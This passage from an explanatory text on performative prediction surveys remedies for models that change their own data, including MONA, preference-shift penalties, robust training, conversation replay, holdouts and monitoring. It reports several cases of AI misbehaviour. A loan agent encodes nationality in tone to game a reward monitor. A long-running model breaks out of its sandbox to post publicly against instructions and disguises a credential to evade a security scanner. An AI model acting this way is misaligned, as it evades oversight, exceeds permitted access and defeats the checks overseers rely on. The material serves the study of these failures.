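In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A separate model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The ordinary agent soon avoided the penalty, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

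Programs trained with MONA normally earn less of the reward that developers measure. This did not matter in the programming task, where the measured reward was misleading, but it is a real loss when the measured reward is right. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, and a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

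Approval doesn't have to be perfect. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to it and compensated by having the agent optimise over a horizon of several steps. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when approval was noisier, but the camera trick returned if the horizon was too long. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. A flattering reply is also a single step, so MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode.

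MONA also fails if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and used the outcome of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of the text, because these hints influenced the frozen copy's decisions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published grid-world result and began to test learned forms of approval. It warns that as approval depends more on outcomes, MONA may turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

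An outer loop could have the same effect, for example if developers trained twenty MONA agents and kept the one with the highest final reward. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so we also don't know how well an overseer could judge the steps of a task that takes days.

### Forecasting how a recommender will change people

The methods so far are meant to remove an incentive, but a developer can't learn from them how much a new recommender would change its users. Carroll and colleagues try to predict this from how users responded to earlier recommenders.

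They describe a user's preferences by a list of numbers u and each item by a list of numbers x. The value of an item to the user is u · x, the sum of the products of matching numbers. A user sees a selection of items and is more likely to choose one with a higher value. The estimation has three stages:

1. A neural network reads a user's history, meaning the selections that earlier recommenders offered and the items the user chose. It estimates the user's present preferences.
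2. Training adjusts the network until the choices that follow from its estimates match the choices in the log.
3. To assess a new recommender, the developer simulates it. It offers a selection, the network predicts a choice, and both become part of the history from which the network estimates the next preferences. Repeating this gives a forecast for as many steps as the developer wants.

The forecast's accuracy is limited by the evidence in the log about how people change. As we saw earlier, three news sites with identical logs could still react differently to a new model. Carroll and colleagues hope that data from many different past recommenders would help the network extrapolate.

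To decide which changes to penalise, they use two reference points for "safe shifts": the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations. Suppose a recommender turns someone who likes gardening into someone who likes gambling, and then shows gambling videos. The penalty is the difference between the videos' value under the new preferences, which is high, and their value under the initial ones, which is low. The penalty would be smaller if the user's taste in gardening books merely broadened.

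Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the total value of the chosen items under three recommenders, measured by different versions of the users' preferences. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum of all three values.

| Preferences used for the valuation | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
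| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so its higher sum is not independent evidence that users were better off.

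These figures come from training on the true rules governing the simulated users, which a real developer would not know. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the learned user model. Under the true rules, the penalised recommender then had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. These ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalised one was more than twice its true value, perhaps because that recommender took users further from the training data.

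Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so a company could check the model's predictions of clicks but not of the preferences behind them. The researchers also set up the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, but real recommenders may not.

A good user model could also be used to train a system that steers people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that a developer who can simulate people's reactions can train a nearly optimal model without trying it on anyone. As in the bank example, minimising performative risk may favour a model that steers people, so someone still has to decide what to penalise.

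### Training for a stated set of shifts

Distributionally robust training is meant for developers who expect the data to change but don't know how. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a single distribution. Robust training starts from a set U of distributions and looks for the model with the lowest worst-case risk:

minimise over θ: the largest Risk(θ, Q) for any Q in U.

If U contains D(θ), the distribution that deployment produces, the model's performative risk cannot exceed this worst case. This holds even if the developer doesn't know which distribution in U will occur.

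Suppose the news site has two models. Model 1 is wrong in 10% of cases from type A readers and 40% of cases from type B readers. Model 2 is wrong in 20% and 30%, respectively.

| Share of type B | Error of model 1 | Error of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 22% |
| 40% (today) | 22% | 24% |
| 60% | 28% | 26% |

If the site expects the share of type B to stay between 20% and 60%, robust training selects model 2, because its worst error in that range is 26%, compared with 28% for model 1. However, model 2 is 2 points less accurate than model 1 today.

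The guarantee fails if deployment causes a kind of change that the set leaves out. The site allowed for changes in who reads, but not in what they click. Suppose the mix of readers stays the same, but model 2 changes what type B readers click, and its error on them rises to 60%. Its overall error is then 36%, above the guaranteed maximum of 26%.

The set U has to describe the likely changes, which requires some knowledge of how people will react to the model. Making U much larger does not help. If U contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.2 of the present one, for example, the worst case under the 0-1 loss adds 20 percentage points to the error of almost any model. The model with the best ordinary score then also has the best worst case, so robust training achieves nothing.

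Developers of self-driving cars and similar systems already write down such limits. Hodge and colleagues call the conditions in which a system must be safe its operational design domain. For a car made for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, whereas a rare European sign is inside it but may hardly appear in the training data. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs while the system is running, and a plan for responding to alerts. Such a monitor may miss concept shift, because the inputs still look familiar.

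### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also take their test inputs from real use instead of inventing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new language model on a uniform sample of real traffic. The new model continues conversations that people had with an earlier model, and the researchers count how often it misbehaves. They compare this with a more traditional evaluation that uses challenging prompts. A model that fails on 10% of challenging prompts might fail on 1% of ordinary ones or on 0.001%. The simulated deployment estimates the ordinary rate directly, and developers don't need to design a separate test for each kind of failure.

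When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases, more often than the challenging prompts did. Its results for smaller changes were mixed. It estimated the rate more accurately than the challenging prompts in only two of five categories, and more accurately than the previous rate in deployment in only three of nine.

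The paper separates two sources of error. The test environment may imitate a model's tools badly, and the beginning of each conversation may come from a different model. To measure the first, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and compared the rate of misbehaviour in these continuations with the rate in the real deployment.

The second error is a small case of induced shift. A person's next message depends on the model's last reply, so a log contains conversations that the old model helped to produce. Replaying them estimates the new model's accuracy term on realistic data but leaves out most of its shift term. If the new model made people dependent on its praise over several months, the old conversations would contain no evidence of that dependence.

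A uniform sample can also miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, developers would have to replay about 300,000 conversations. The prompts should be harder for a model to recognise as a test because real people wrote them, but a poorly simulated tool could still reveal the test.

### Keeping some people on the old model

Measuring the shift term requires deploying the model. In a staged release, a company gives the model to a small share of users and gradually adds more if nothing goes wrong. It can also keep a holdout, a random group that stays on the old model after everyone else has switched.

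With a holdout, the news site can sample two distributions at the same time. In the earlier example, the new model's error would be 13.5% on cases from its own readers and 24% on cases from the holdout, where the site runs the model without showing its choices. The difference of −10.5 points is the shift term. As in an A/B test, outside events affect both groups and so do not distort the comparison. The site must assign readers at random and keep counting readers who leave.

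A holdout can also reveal harm that does not show up in the error rate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors respond to a prediction of death by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct, so the model would score very well on accuracy. A trial that withheld the prediction from the doctors of randomly chosen patients might show that more of those patients survive. This is similar to scoring a counterfactual oracle on answers that nobody reads. But the trial would raise ethical problems if the predictions were helping patients.

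The comparison works only if one group's model does not affect the other group. Suppose each reader of the news site writes two hostile comments a week under the old model. The new model adds one for each reader who has it. It also makes discussions angrier for everyone, which adds another four if all readers have it, and proportionally fewer if only some do. With 95% of readers on the new model, the averages are:

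- new model: 2 + 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 6.8 comments a week;
- holdout: 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.8 comments a week.

The site would conclude that the new model adds one comment per reader, but switching everyone to it adds five. The holdout readers take part in the same discussions, so most of the effect reaches both groups and cancels out when the site compares them. The groups can also affect each other through training if the site retrains both models on clicks from all readers.

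One solution is to assign whole towns instead of individual readers, which works if people mostly argue with others from their own town. The sample is then perhaps 40 towns instead of 100,000 readers, so the estimate is much less precise. If people all over the world use and discuss a chatbot, there may be no separate groups to assign.

To catch slow effects, the company could keep the holdout for years, but it would have to maintain an old model and deny some users any improvements. It would also probably want to replace the new model before the results arrived.

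### Monitoring a long-running model

Staged release also limits the damage from failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work on its own for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored its behaviour.

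In one task, the model worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the competition's rules required entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's rules. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work publicly.

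In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so the scanner would not recognise it, and openly wrote that this was why. Controls that check one action at a time can miss such behaviour because each step may look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI says that its existing evaluations had not captured these failures. It does not report how the model scored on them, so we can't tell whether the model passed tests for this kind of behaviour or was never tested for it. OpenAI suggests that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss what a more persistent model does. If so, the earlier results may have been correct for short tasks but given little information about long ones.

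OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user has checked it. OpenAI then recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including an attempt to connect without a good reason to other employees' machines.

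This replay is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI designed them in response to such incidents. Testing them on the same situations is a little like scoring a model on its training data. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The period after OpenAI restored limited access is a better test, because the tasks were new. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then, although it could report only what the monitor and staff detected.

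OpenAI also reports that when models did better on the evaluations derived from incidents, they behaved more safely in deployment. This supports building tests from real use, but OpenAI again gives no figures. One drawback of the monitor is that it interrupts people. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt them less often.

Withdrawing a model does not always undo its effects. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. In this case the effect was a better competition result. If a chatbot had changed what its users want, or a recommender had driven readers away, those effects would also remain after the model was withdrawn.

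### Which remedy for which gap?

DAgger, described earlier, belongs with the methods below because it reduces compounding errors by collecting data in the states the policy visits.

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Training rewards self-fulfilling answers | Questions that an automatic system can check while the answer stays hidden | Published answers still change the outcome |
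| Path-specific objective | Training rewards changes to a delicate part of the world | An estimate of how that part would have developed by default | Accidental changes, or harm to something nobody marked as delicate |
| MONA | Training rewards early steps that set up an undeserved reward later | An overseer who judges steps without seeing their results | Cheating in a single step, or good plans that the overseer cannot foresee |
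| Penalty on preference shift | Old data do not show how a new recommender will change people | Varied past data and a choice of safe shifts | A poor forecast, or a penalty on changes that people would welcome |
| Distributionally robust training | Inputs in use differ from those in the test | A set that contains the distribution deployment produces | A shift outside the set |
| Replaying real conversations | Test prompts differ from real ones | Recent traffic and faithful copies of tools | Rare failures, or changes in how people respond to the new model |
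| Staged release with a holdout | Nobody has measured the shift term | Groups that do not affect each other, and enough time | Spillover and slow effects |
| Monitoring and rollback | Nobody foresaw the failure | Signs that a monitor can detect, and the power to stop the model | Harm that goes unnoticed or that nobody can reverse |
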